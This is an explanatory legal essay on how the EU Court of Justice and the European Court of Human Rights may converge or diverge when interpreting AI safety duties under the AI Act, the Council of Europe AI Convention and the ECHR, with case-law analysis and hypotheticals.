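# How Separate High Courts May Interpret Overlapping AI Safety Duties

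## Europe's two legal orders and their rules on AI

AI developers and governments in Europe are subject to two legal orders, systems of law that each have their own sources, rules of validity and highest court. The first is the law of the European Union (EU), whose final interpreter is the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in Luxembourg. EU law includes the AI Act, a 2024 statute that places duties directly on companies and public bodies that provide or use artificial intelligence. The second legal order is based on the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), a 1950 treaty whose final interpreter is the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) in Strasbourg. Neither court ranks above the other or can set aside the other's judgments.

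The two legal orders overlap in subject matter. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights. The ECHR obliges states to respect many of the same rights and, under the doctrine of positive obligations, to protect people against private parties too. A dispute about police use of facial recognition, or about a chatbot that contributed to a death, could reach either court, though by different routes and with different parties. If the courts interpreted the safety duties differently, developers of frontier models would quickly be affected, since they usually offer one model across Europe.

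### The two courts and the cases they hear

The EU's 27 member states have given common institutions the power to make law for all of them. An EU regulation such as the AI Act applies in every member state without a national statute to carry it out. The EU also has its own catalogue of rights, the Charter of Fundamental Rights (the EU Charter), which binds the EU's institutions in everything they do and the member states when they implement EU law.

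The Council of Europe is a separate organisation, founded in 1949. Its 46 members include all the EU states as well as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. It cannot legislate and works through treaties, which states join one by one. There are more than 200 of these, counting protocols and related agreements. Most rely on some form of monitoring. According to Europewatchdog's *Council of Europe Treaties*, the member states went further with the ECHR from the start by founding a court that can hear complaints of violations. The ECHR binds all 46 members but not the EU, which has not yet become a party.

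Questions about the meaning of EU law mostly reach the CJEU from national courts. A national judge who is unsure what a term in the AI Act means can suspend the case and send the CJEU a question, known as a preliminary reference. National courts of last resort must in principle do so. The national judge then decides the case in line with the CJEU's answer, which courts in other member states also follow. A preliminary reference can also concern the validity of an EU act. If the CJEU finds that the act breaches the EU Charter, it declares the act invalid.

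Cases can also start at the CJEU. A company that receives a decision from the European Commission, the EU's executive, has about two months to ask the General Court, the lower of the CJEU's two courts, to annul it. The losing side can appeal on points of law. Challenging general legislation is much harder for a company, because it must usually show that the legislation affects it directly and individually. The Commission can sue a member state that fails to apply EU law, and the CJEU can impose financial penalties on a state that ignores the resulting judgment. Nobody can sue a private company directly before the CJEU, so a user who wants damages from an AI developer starts in a national court.

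The ECtHR hears complaints only against states. Individuals, groups and private organisations, including companies, can complain. The applicant must claim to be a victim of a violation, must first have used the remedies available in national courts, and must apply within four months of the final national decision. One state can also bring a case against another. If the ECtHR finds a violation, it can order the state to pay compensation and sometimes indicates other steps, such as reopening a trial. It cannot strike down a statute, quash a national judgment or fine a company. The judgment binds the state under international law, and the Committee of Ministers, made up of representatives of the member states' governments, supervises compliance.

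An AI developer can complain to the ECtHR about a state, for instance over a search of its offices by a national authority. The ECtHR would declare a complaint about the EU inadmissible, because the EU is not a party to the ECHR. A developer that objects to a Commission fine must therefore go to the CJEU and rely on the EU Charter. Someone harmed by an AI system cannot bring a case against the developer at the ECtHR and has to argue that a state failed in its duty to protect them. Where a state has only carried out a strict EU obligation, the ECtHR presumes that the state complied with the ECHR. This is known as the presumption of equivalent protection.

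### The AI Act's duties on frontier developers

The AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and contains a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. These are models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The Act classes some of these models as having systemic risk, and the duties on their providers are the frontier duties. They apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

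The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It moved the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and added a ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. It left the frontier duties almost entirely unchanged. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a comparison of the old and new wording by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the same definition of systemic risk, compute threshold and list of duties as before. The substantive change in the chapter on general-purpose models is that the Commission now assesses codes of practice for adequacy and no longer approves them by a formal legal act.

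Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it.

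This definition leaves a court much to decide. Each new leading model raises the bar for what counts as high-impact, and the list of harms is very broad. The same sentence covers both a model that helps someone attack a power grid and damage to fundamental rights, with no guidance on how to weigh one against the other. The reference to fundamental rights is also where the AI Act comes closest to the matters the ECtHR decides. Article 1 of the Act ties those rights to the EU Charter, so the CJEU would read them first as Charter rights.

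To make classification workable, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A processor performing 10^15 steps per second would need about 317 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand of them working together would need less than twelve days. The Commission can adjust the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

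Classification then proceeds as follows:

- The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it, which can happen while training is still under way.
- With its notification the provider may argue that this particular model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its classification.
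- The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, or one below the threshold whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.
- A provider whose model the Commission has designated on that basis can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons.

A designation is a decision addressed to a company, so the company can challenge it before the CJEU. Such a challenge could well be the first case in which the court has to interpret the term "systemic risk".

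The duties come in two layers. The first, in Article 53, applies to all general-purpose models. Providers must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. They must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers that release a model openly, with its weights, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model presents systemic risk.

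Article 55 adds the duties specific to frontier models. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail or cause harm. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including those that stem from development. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

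The article sets no numerical limit on the risk that may remain after mitigation, and words such as "adequate" don't specify how much effort is required. Providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, or on a harmonised European standard once one exists. A provider that uses neither must convince the Commission that its own methods are sufficient.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, yet Article 55 lists development among the sources of risk that a provider must assess. It is therefore debatable how far this duty reaches into a laboratory that is still training its next model. The definition of a serious incident also leaves room for interpretation. It covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental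 rights, so whether a developer has something to report can depend on how a court interprets those rights. The definition also refers to incidents involving AI systems, meaning finished applications, although Article 55 requires the developer of the underlying model to report them.

Only the Commission enforces these duties. Article 88 gives it exclusive powers over general-purpose models, and national authorities can only ask it to use them. The Digital Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, with exceptions that include products under EU safety legislation and certain systems used by the police and the courts. Large developers' chatbots will generally fall under the Commission's authority.

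Centralised enforcement affects which cases can reach the ECtHR. A company fined by a national authority can bring a case against the state concerned before the ECtHR, but a developer fined by the Commission normally has no state to bring a case against, so its case ends at the CJEU.

The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators access to source code, model weights and everything that the developer's own employees can see, and the Commission may require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a prima facie finding of an infringement. According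 to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), these rules entered into force on 10 August 2026.

Article 101 adds fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million; the €15 million ceiling applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose a fine for an intentional or negligent breach of the Act, for withholding information, for refusing access to a model or for ignoring a measure it has requested. The CJEU has unlimited jurisdiction over the fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them.

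### The AI Convention's duties on states

The Council of Europe has its own AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (No. 225 in its treaty series, here called the AI Convention). It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and states outside Europe can join it. Its duties fall on the parties, meaning the states and the EU. It binds companies only through the laws that parties adopt to implement it.

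The first five articles set the aim and scope. Article 1 requires the parties to ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to adapt their measures to the severity and probability of harm. Article 2 defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the AI Act, so the definitions alone are unlikely to cause disagreement about what counts as AI.

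Article 3 requires a party to apply the Convention to its public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. The party must also "address" the risks of AI in all other private activity, either by applying the Convention's principles or by taking other appropriate measures. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles through the AI Act. Parties need not apply the Convention to activities that protect national security, although these must still respect international human rights law. The Convention does not cover national defence. The AI Act has a comparable exclusion but the ECHR has none, so a state's use of AI for intelligence work can come before the ECtHR even where neither AI instrument applies.

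Article 4 requires consistency with the human rights obligations that a party already has under international and domestic law. It creates no new list of rights. Article 5 covers democratic institutions and the rule of law, including judicial independence, access to justice and people's ability to form opinions freely. The next chapter sets out principles of human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Further provisions deal with remedies for people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected.

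Article 16 of the Convention, on risk management, is the nearest counterpart to Article 55 of the AI Act. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take account of a system's context and intended use and the views of the people it may affect, and must continue throughout its life, with monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must include testing before first use. Each party must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. These duties resemble those in the AI Act but are much more general. The Convention has no compute threshold, no special category for the most capable models and no fines. Two parties could implement Article 16 very differently without either being clearly in breach.

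A political body, the Conference of the Parties, supervises the Convention. It is made up of the parties' representatives, who meet to discuss how the Convention is working and can recommend how to interpret it. Each party reports to the Conference on what it has done and must have an effective oversight body at home. Parties that disagree about the Convention's meaning settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, possibly with the Conference's help.

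The AI Convention has no court of its own, and the ECtHR cannot find a state in breach of it because the ECtHR decides complaints only under the ECHR and its protocols. The ECtHR may mention the AI Convention as background when it interprets the ECHR, as it does with other international texts. The CJEU could come closer to applying the AI Convention directly, because international agreements that the EU has concluded become part of EU law once they are in force. The CJEU can then interpret them for the purposes of EU law, so it may be the first court to give a binding interpretation of this Council of Europe treaty.

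The AI Convention is not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, as stored on 23 October 2026, lists no other ratification and 21 signatories. The Council of Europe (2026) gave the same number in June, when Albania signed.

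The Convention needs five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. The encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives the same rule. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three. None of its 27 member states has signed separately, so the missing ratifications will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. Even if four of them ratified in December 2026, the Convention would not take effect before 1 April 2027.

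Several websites give a different account. Werner (2024) wrote in an update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* that enough states had ratified the treaty, including the United Kingdom, France and Norway, and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The Dutch register lists the United Kingdom and Norway as having signed but not ratified, and does not list France.

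### Three kinds of divergence

The disagreement between two courts about AI that has the mildest practical effects is a difference in strictness, where one court demands more than the other and meeting the stricter demand satisfies both. Under Article 5 of the AI Act, police who want to use live facial recognition in public need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority. If the ECtHR held that only a judge could authorise its use at political demonstrations, a police force that always went to a judge would comply with both legal orders. This solution is not available, however, if EU law sets a maximum as well as a minimum standard, because a state could then no longer impose the stricter requirement.

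A difference in meaning arises when the courts read the same term or right differently, so that the same facts fall into different legal categories. For example, a chatbot might infer from a user's questions that she has a serious illness. One court might hold that the inference itself interferes with her private life, and the other that interference begins only when somebody stores or discloses the inference. Under the AI Act, that classification could determine whether there is a serious incident to report. A developer cannot always solve the problem by being more cautious, because the category may also determine which rules apply and who enforces them.

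Duties are incompatible when obeying one court's reading means breaching the other's. The CJEU might hold, for example, that EU data protection law requires developers to erase conversations with a chatbot as soon as the service no longer needs them. The ECtHR might hold that states must make developers keep the same conversations for some years, so that the police can investigate deaths in which a chatbot may have played a part. A state would then violate the ECHR by enforcing erasure and EU law by ordering retention. The state would face the conflict first, because only states answer to the ECtHR, but the developer would still have to either delete the records or keep them.

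## The case that the two courts will agree

One reason to expect the CJEU and the ECtHR to agree is that there was overlap between those who made the AI Convention and those who made the EU AI Act. All 27 EU states also belong to the Council of Europe, and the European Commission took part in negotiating the Convention while the EU was still working on the Act. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI and the EU AI Act*, Parona (2025) defends a "complementary view" of the two instruments, in which the Convention addresses rights, democracy and the rule of law more fully, while the Act provides detailed requirements and authorities that can enforce them. He adds that the two texts became more alike during drafting, as drafters added more protection for fundamental rights to the Act.

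Similar rules can still produce different judgments, so the case for agreement depends mostly on how judges have to interpret them.

### Charter rights that follow the ECHR

Article 52(3) of the EU Charter is the main legal link between the two courts. It requires Charter rights that correspond to ECHR rights to have the same meaning and scope, but allows EU law to give more protection.

Suppose the chatbot infers a serious illness from a user's questions, and a national court asks the CJEU whether the inference interferes with her private life. The CJEU would first identify the relevant Charter right, which is Article 7 on respect for private and family life. It would then check whether the ECHR contains a corresponding right. The official explanations to the Charter, which courts must take into account, match Article 7 with Article 8 of the ECHR. The CJEU would therefore give Article 7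 the same meaning as Article 8, including the meaning developed in the ECtHR's judgments. If the ECtHR had already held that such an inference interferes with private life, the CJEU would have to start from that position. It would then consider whether EU law, such as data protection legislation, protects the user further.

The CJEU reasoned in this way in *McB* (2010). An unmarried father in Ireland claimed that the mother had wrongfully taken their children to England, but Irish law gave him no custody rights without a court order. The CJEU held that Article 7 of the Charter must have the same meaning that the ECtHR gives Article 8 of the ECHR. It then accepted the Irish rule, relying on an ECtHR decision about a French father.

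Under Article 52(3), the CJEU may require more protection than the ECtHR for a corresponding right, but not less. Any disagreement should therefore be about strictness, and a developer that meets the CJEU's standard should satisfy both courts. This reasoning works well when only one person's rights are at stake, but less well when rights compete, because more protection for one person can mean less for another. If the CJEU required a developer to keep a politician's personal data out of a chatbot's answers, it would strengthen the politician's privacy but limit what voters could learn. The ECtHR might weigh those rights differently, and then neither court's standard would simply be higher.

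Article 52(3) also leaves gaps. The explanations list no ECHR counterpart for Article 8 of the Charter, a separate right to the protection of personal data, although the ECtHR protects such data as part of private life. Article 52(3) does not bind the ECtHR either, so if the ECtHR raised its standard after a CJEU judgment, the two courts would differ until a new case allowed the CJEU to raise its own.

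The ECHR has no equivalent for many terms in the frontier duties, such as "high-impact capabilities", so the CJEU will usually be the only one of the two courts that has to interpret them. That makes conflict less likely, though not because the courts agree.

### A shared definition of an AI system

Courts can also disagree about which technology a rule covers. The AI Act and the AI Convention both define an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The AI Act includes operation with "varying levels of autonomy" in the definition, while the Convention mentions differences in autonomy in a separate sentence. A system with no autonomy might therefore fall under the Convention but not the Act. However, a system that infers how to produce its outputs will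 nearly always have some autonomy.

The drafters intended this similarity. In its explanatory report on the Convention, the Council of Europe (2024) traced the definition to one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised in November 2023, and said that a shared definition would help states apply different AI instruments coherently. It added that the Convention's definition applies only to the Convention and that parties may specify it further, provided they do not narrow it.

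The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) calls the two definitions "fully aligned" and the Convention's principles fully consistent with the AI Act's aims and requirements. The Commission had a legal reason to stress this overlap, because the EU has exclusive power to conclude an international agreement that may affect its common rules. It relied on the overlap to argue that the EU should join the Convention without its member states. The definitions' wording supports the claim that they align. The consistency of the principles is weaker evidence that the courts will agree, because principles this general are compatible with many different laws.

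The shared definition is also of limited use for frontier duties, which apply to models rather than finished systems, although the explanatory report includes building and fine-tuning models among the activities the Convention covers. The ECHR does not define AI, and the ECtHR asks whether a state has interfered with someone's rights or failed to protect them, whatever the technology.

### The AI Convention within EU law

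The Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, approved the AI Convention in April 2026 in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The decision requires the EU to implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. In a declaration attached to the decision, the EU says it will use the AI Act to apply the Convention's principles to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there. A frontier developer in the EU should therefore not face a second set of duties under the Convention.

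Other countries have made different choices. According to the Dutch government's treaty database, Norway has declared that it will apply the principles and obligations to private actors but has not named a particular law. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

Under Article 27(2) of the Convention, parties that are EU members apply EU rules in their relations with each other, as long as they respect the Convention's object and purpose and apply it fully towards other parties. The explanatory report includes court decisions among these EU rules, so they would include CJEU judgments on the AI Act. Article 27(2) also applies to other parties to the extent that EU rules bind them, which could include Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein through their participation in the EU's internal market.

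Article 27(2) has little to apply to for now, because the Council of the European Union decided that only the EU should become a party unless it cannot get the 27 votes it wants in the Conference of the Parties. In that case, the Commission should propose that the member states join as well.

Parona thinks a conflict could arise if a national authority relied on Article 16(4) of the Convention, its provision on bans, to prohibit a system that meets all the AI Act's requirements. But the member states have no separate treaty obligation on which to base such a ban while they remain outside the Convention.

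Under Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, all agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states, so the Convention will bind them once it is in force. In *Haegeman* (1974), the CJEU held that such an agreement forms an integral part of EU law and that national courts can therefore ask the CJEU to interpret it. These agreements rank below the EU's founding treaties but above ordinary legislation, so the CJEU interprets legislation, including the AI Act, consistently with them as far as possible.

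Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. In Verfassungsblog's *Of Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights Charters* (2024), the legal scholar Giovanni Zaccaroni describes how EU judges could look to the Convention to decide what a proper assessment involves. If national courts referred to the same texts, he argues, a "common constitutional language" could develop. He also warns that the growing number of rights instruments could undermine legal certainty.

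The Convention may still have only a modest influence on the CJEU. The EU chose to implement the Convention through the AI Act, so the court could easily conclude that complying with the Act is enough. It is also unlikely to strike down part of the Act for breaching the Convention, because it generally reviews EU law only against treaty provisions that are unconditional and sufficiently precise. The CJEU's reading would not bind the ECtHR or parties outside the EU.

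### Using one treaty to interpret another

Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires treaty interpreters to consider relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. Stoyanova relies on this rule in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* to argue that the AI Convention and EU law, particularly the AI Act, should be read in light of each other.

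She expects the Convention and human rights law to influence each other. Human rights law helps to interpret the Convention, and the Convention's principles can guide human rights law, which does not yet have precise standards for AI. For example, she suggests that the principles of dignity and autonomy could in some contexts support a right not to be subject to AI-generated decisions.

The Vienna Convention supports using human rights treaties more firmly than it supports using the AI Act. The Act is EU legislation and does not apply between, for example, the United Kingdom and Japan, both of which have signed the AI Convention. In a 2006 dispute over genetically modified products, a World Trade Organization panel read Article 31(3)(c) as covering only rules that bind every party to the treaty being interpreted. Some international lawyers prefer a looser reading.

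Stoyanova also criticises the AI Convention's vocabulary. The Convention refers to risks, adverse impacts and the potential to interfere with rights without making clear how these differ. It requires some safeguards only where AI "significantly" affects human rights, although human rights law generally requires a remedy for minor interferences too. A judge who consulted the Convention could find support for more than one answer.

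The ECtHR is fairly willing to draw on other treaties when it interprets the ECHR. In *Demir and Baykara v Turkey* (2008), the Turkish courts had refused to recognise a collective agreement between a union of municipal employees and the city of Gaziantep. The ECtHR had previously held that freedom of association under the ECHR did not include a right to bargain collectively. It changed that position in *Demir*, drawing on conventions of the International Labour Organization, the European Social Charter and the EU Charter.

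Turkey objected that it had not accepted the relevant articles of the Social Charter. The ECtHR replied that it could take account of treaties a state had not ratified if they showed a continuous evolution in international law, or in the law of most European states, and common ground among modern societies.

On this reasoning, the ECtHR could use the AI Convention in a case against France or Germany, neither of which is joining it separately. It could also cite the AI Act as evidence of common ground among 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members. A low number of ratifications would not prevent the court from using the Convention. In *Marckx v Belgium* (1979), on the rights of children born outside marriage, it drew on two treaties that few states had ratified. Unlike the AI Convention, though, those treaties were in force. The Convention's explanatory report also states that it is not intended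 to create new human rights obligations, so the ECtHR could more easily cite it to support an existing reading of the ECHR than to extend one.

### The Istanbul Convention as a precedent

The Istanbul Convention, a 2011 Council of Europe treaty on violence against women and domestic violence, allows a partial test of these arguments. Like the AI Convention, it has no court of its own. A group of experts called GREVIO monitors how parties carry it out. The EU joined in 2023 for matters within its own powers, and both courts have used the treaty in their judgments.

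In *WS* (C-621/21), which the CJEU decided in January 2024, a Turkish woman of Kurdish origin had applied for protection in Bulgaria. She said she had escaped a forced marriage and a violent husband and feared an honour killing if she returned. To count as a refugee under EU legislation, she had to fear persecution for one of several listed reasons, which include membership of "a particular social group". Article 60 of the Istanbul Convention requires parties to ensure that gender-based violence against women may be recognised as persecution. The CJEU interpreted the EU legislation in light of that article and held that women as a whole may form such a group in countries where they face violence because of their gender. Bulgaria had not ratified the Convention, but the CJEU considered it relevant because the EU had joined.

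The ECtHR has also used the Istanbul Convention to decide how well states must protect people from domestic violence. In *Talpis v Italy* (2017), the authorities took months to act on a woman's complaint about her husband, who later stabbed her and killed their son. The court referred to the Istanbul Convention when explaining why such complaints need special diligence, and found that Italy had violated the ECHR.

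In *Kurt v Austria* (2021), a father had shot his eight-year-old son at school after the police had barred him from the family's home. The ECtHR held that authorities must respond immediately to reports of domestic violence and make their own proactive and comprehensive assessment of the risk. It drew on the Istanbul Convention and GREVIO's submissions. It found by ten votes to seven that Austria had done enough.

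These cases are good evidence that both courts will take a Council of Europe treaty seriously even though neither is responsible for enforcing it. We can infer little from them about how the courts would handle a disagreement, because they were deciding different questions. The CJEU was deciding who qualifies as a refugee, and the ECtHR was deciding what the police and other authorities owed to victims. In *WS* the CJEU could rely on a provision of the EU treaties that requires asylum policy to comply with other relevant treaties. No such provision supports the AI Act, so the Convention's influence would depend on the CJEU's general practice of interpreting legislation consistently with the EU's agreements.

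Article 51 of the Istanbul Convention requires authorities to assess the risk of death, the seriousness of the situation and the risk of repeated violence. Even with that guidance, the judges in *Kurt* were almost evenly divided over whether Austria's assessment was adequate. Article 16 of the AI Convention is much vaguer about what a risk assessment must contain, so both courts could cite it and still expect different precautions against the same model.

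## The case that the two courts will part

Vague wording is one reason to expect the CJEU and the ECtHR to disagree. A more specific reason is that the laws they interpret have different aims, and both courts pay close attention to those aims.

### Market law and human rights law

The AI Act is largely product-safety law. The provider of a high-risk system checks it against fixed requirements and can then sell it in all 27 member states. The EU adopted the Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise national laws for the internal market. Article 1 of the Act names the functioning of that market as an aim, along with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The AI Convention and the ECHR exist to protect rights and have no comparable market aim.

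De Conca argues in *Retroactive Implementation* that this makes the Act a poor instrument for carrying out the Convention. She thinks product-safety law should be limited to hazards that technical and procedural measures can address. She also criticises the Act for giving individuals no rights and few remedies. The claim about rights is slightly too strong because, as Parona points out, Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of some decisions based on a high-risk system's output.

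In *Convergence or Divergence?*, Strzępek (2025) tested the hypothesis that the Act and the Convention "diverge significantly in their objects and purposes". He defined a law's object as its content and its purpose as the result its makers want. He looked for both in the opening articles and, for the Act, in its legal basis in the EU treaties.

Strzępek found that the Convention's object is to help apply human rights between private parties as well as against the state, and its purpose is to protect existing rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Act's object is to identify who is involved with particular kinds of AI and set out their rights and duties, and its main purpose is a working internal market. He nevertheless concluded that his hypothesis had "not been entirely validated", because the Convention's concern with values and the Act's technical approach complement each other.

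*Comparative Analysis of the EU AI Act* (Kovács, 2026) calls much the same differences a "bifurcation". Both studies compare texts rather than judgments, so neither can show how courts will behave. Strzępek's findings arguably support his hypothesis better than his conclusion suggests, since judges can still reach different results under two laws whose texts complement each other.

Purpose matters because both courts consider it when they interpret law. Article 31(1) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to read a treaty's words in their context and in light of its object and purpose. Strzępek notes that the CJEU uses comparable methods for EU legislation and strongly emphasizes purpose. The ECtHR often starts from the principle that rights must be "practical and effective". It set out this principle in *Airey v Ireland* (1979), where a woman could not afford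 a lawyer to obtain a separation from her husband.

In *Polydor* (1982), the CJEU interpreted similar wording in two treaties differently because the treaties had different aims. A record company wanted to stop British shops from selling Bee Gees albums imported from Portugal, which had not yet joined the European Community, the EU's predecessor. The Community's rules on free movement of goods would have prevented the company from blocking albums from a member state. A trade agreement with Portugal contained similar rules, but the CJEU held that the agreement did not aim to create a single market, so the company could use its copyright to stop the imports.

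In its 1991 opinion on a planned economic area with neighbouring countries, the CJEU stated more generally that identical wording does not necessarily require identical interpretation (*Re the Draft Treaty on a European Economic Area (No 1)*).

Suppose both courts had to decide whether a recruitment tool endangers applicants' rights. The CJEU would have reason to prefer a test based on the type of tool and its intended use, because providers could apply it before selling the tool and get the same answer in every member state. The ECtHR would look at what happened to a particular applicant and whether she had effective protection. A tool could pass the CJEU's test and still lead to a violation of the ECHR.

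### Fixed risk classes and a graduated duty

The two courts also examine different parties' conduct. In a dispute about the AI Act, the CJEU may have to decide what steps a provider should have taken. The ECtHR examines whether a state's own laws and authorities protected the applicant, so the state cannot defend itself simply by showing that the provider took those steps.

*Regulating AI from Europe* (Presno Linera and Meuwese, 2025) describes the Convention's duties as essentially obligations of result, which leave states to choose the means. The Act often prescribes the means too, for example by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. But Stoyanova points out that harm alone never establishes a violation of human rights law. It also matters whether the state knew or should have known of the risk, could have prevented the harm, and could reasonably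 have been expected to act. So in practice, a state's duty to protect people is closer to a duty to take reasonable steps than to an obligation of result.

The instruments also treat risk differently. The AI Act sets fixed classes, which include banned uses, high-risk uses, and certain other systems that carry lighter duties. Presno Linera and Meuwese attribute these classes to the Act's product-safety approach, under which providers need to know before a sale which requirements apply.

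The Convention has no such classes. Its earliest draft included several levels of risk, some of which could lead to bans, but the negotiators soon removed them. Stoyanova notes that the reasons can't be documented because the negotiations were confidential. The final text keeps only the general duty to adapt measures to the harm, and this duty covers any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

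Parona considers the difference more formal than substantial, because the Act also requires providers to keep managing risks after classification. But that requirement applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not narrow the difference for systems outside that class.

Article 6(3) of the Act makes this possible even in sensitive areas such as employment, asylum and policing. A system used in one of the listed areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. This applies if the system's intended role is one of the following:

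- to perform a narrow procedural task;
- to improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- to detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- to prepare for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

A system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. For other systems, the provider makes the initial assessment and must document it. Stoyanova criticises the exception because the risk must come from the system itself rather than from the authority's final decision, yet the Act sets no standard for proving that link or for measuring whether a risk is "significant".

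### A translation tool in an asylum case

Suppose a national asylum office uses AI to translate the documents that applicants submit. Asylum is one of the Act's listed areas, but recital 53 gives the translation of initial documents as an example of a preparatory task. The provider therefore concludes that the tool is not high-risk and that the requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight do not apply.

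An applicant submits a letter in which his brother warns him that the police have issued a warrant for his arrest. In the tool's translation, the police have withdrawn the warrant. The official handling the case decides that the letter contradicts the applicant's account and rejects his claim. The national courts uphold the decision without ordering a new translation.

If the applicant complained to the ECtHR, the tool's class under the AI Act would not decide the case. Since *Soering v United Kingdom* (1989), the court has held that a state violates the ECHR if it sends someone to a country where they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment. National authorities must examine such a claim rigorously. In *Singh and Others v Belgium* (2012), the court found a violation because Belgian authorities had dismissed documents that could have supported a family's claim to be Afghan refugees,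 without checking whether the documents were genuine.

The applicant could therefore win against the state even if the provider had followed the AI Act. The asylum office could still satisfy both legal orders by having a human translator check the decisive documents, so the courts would not yet be in conflict. Their interpretations would differ if the CJEU held that such tools pose no significant risk to fundamental rights and the ECtHR found that relying on one had created such a risk.

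Other parts of EU law make that less likely. EU asylum legislation requires careful examination of each claim, and the EU Charter prohibits sending people to countries where they face a serious risk of torture. The CJEU could find the asylum decision unlawful without reconsidering the tool's class.

If the tool ran on a frontier model, the model's developer would still have to assess systemic risks under Article 55. One mistranslated letter would hardly count as a systemic risk, but a single victim is enough for a case before the ECtHR. A developer could therefore reasonably treat a very low error rate as acceptable under Article 55, while a state that relied on the model without checking its output could still violate the ECHR in individual cases.

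### Exclusions for national security and research

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company operates them. *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains the military exclusion by referring to Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states.

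According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, the exclusion grew out of member states' response to CJEU rulings on surveillance. In 2021, they tried to add a similar exception, covering both public and private bodies, to a proposed regulation on electronic privacy.

The ECHR has no such exclusion. It lets states restrict certain rights, including privacy and freedom of expression, to protect national security if the restriction has a legal basis and is necessary in a democratic society. In a war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a state can suspend some of its duties under the ECHR, but never the ban on torture.

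This difference in scope may reduce direct conflicts, because the CJEU cannot contradict the ECtHR about an activity outside EU law. Disputes are more likely where a system serves several purposes. For example, a tool that analyses messages for both an intelligence agency and the ordinary police is not exclusively for national security. Verfassungsblog notes that national security is hard to separate from public security, and that a future ruling could bring the Act's scope back into line with the CJEU's earlier case law. The exclusion also refers to AI systems rather than models, so a frontier developer that offers its model generally on the EU market keeps its duties even if an intelligence agency is a customer.

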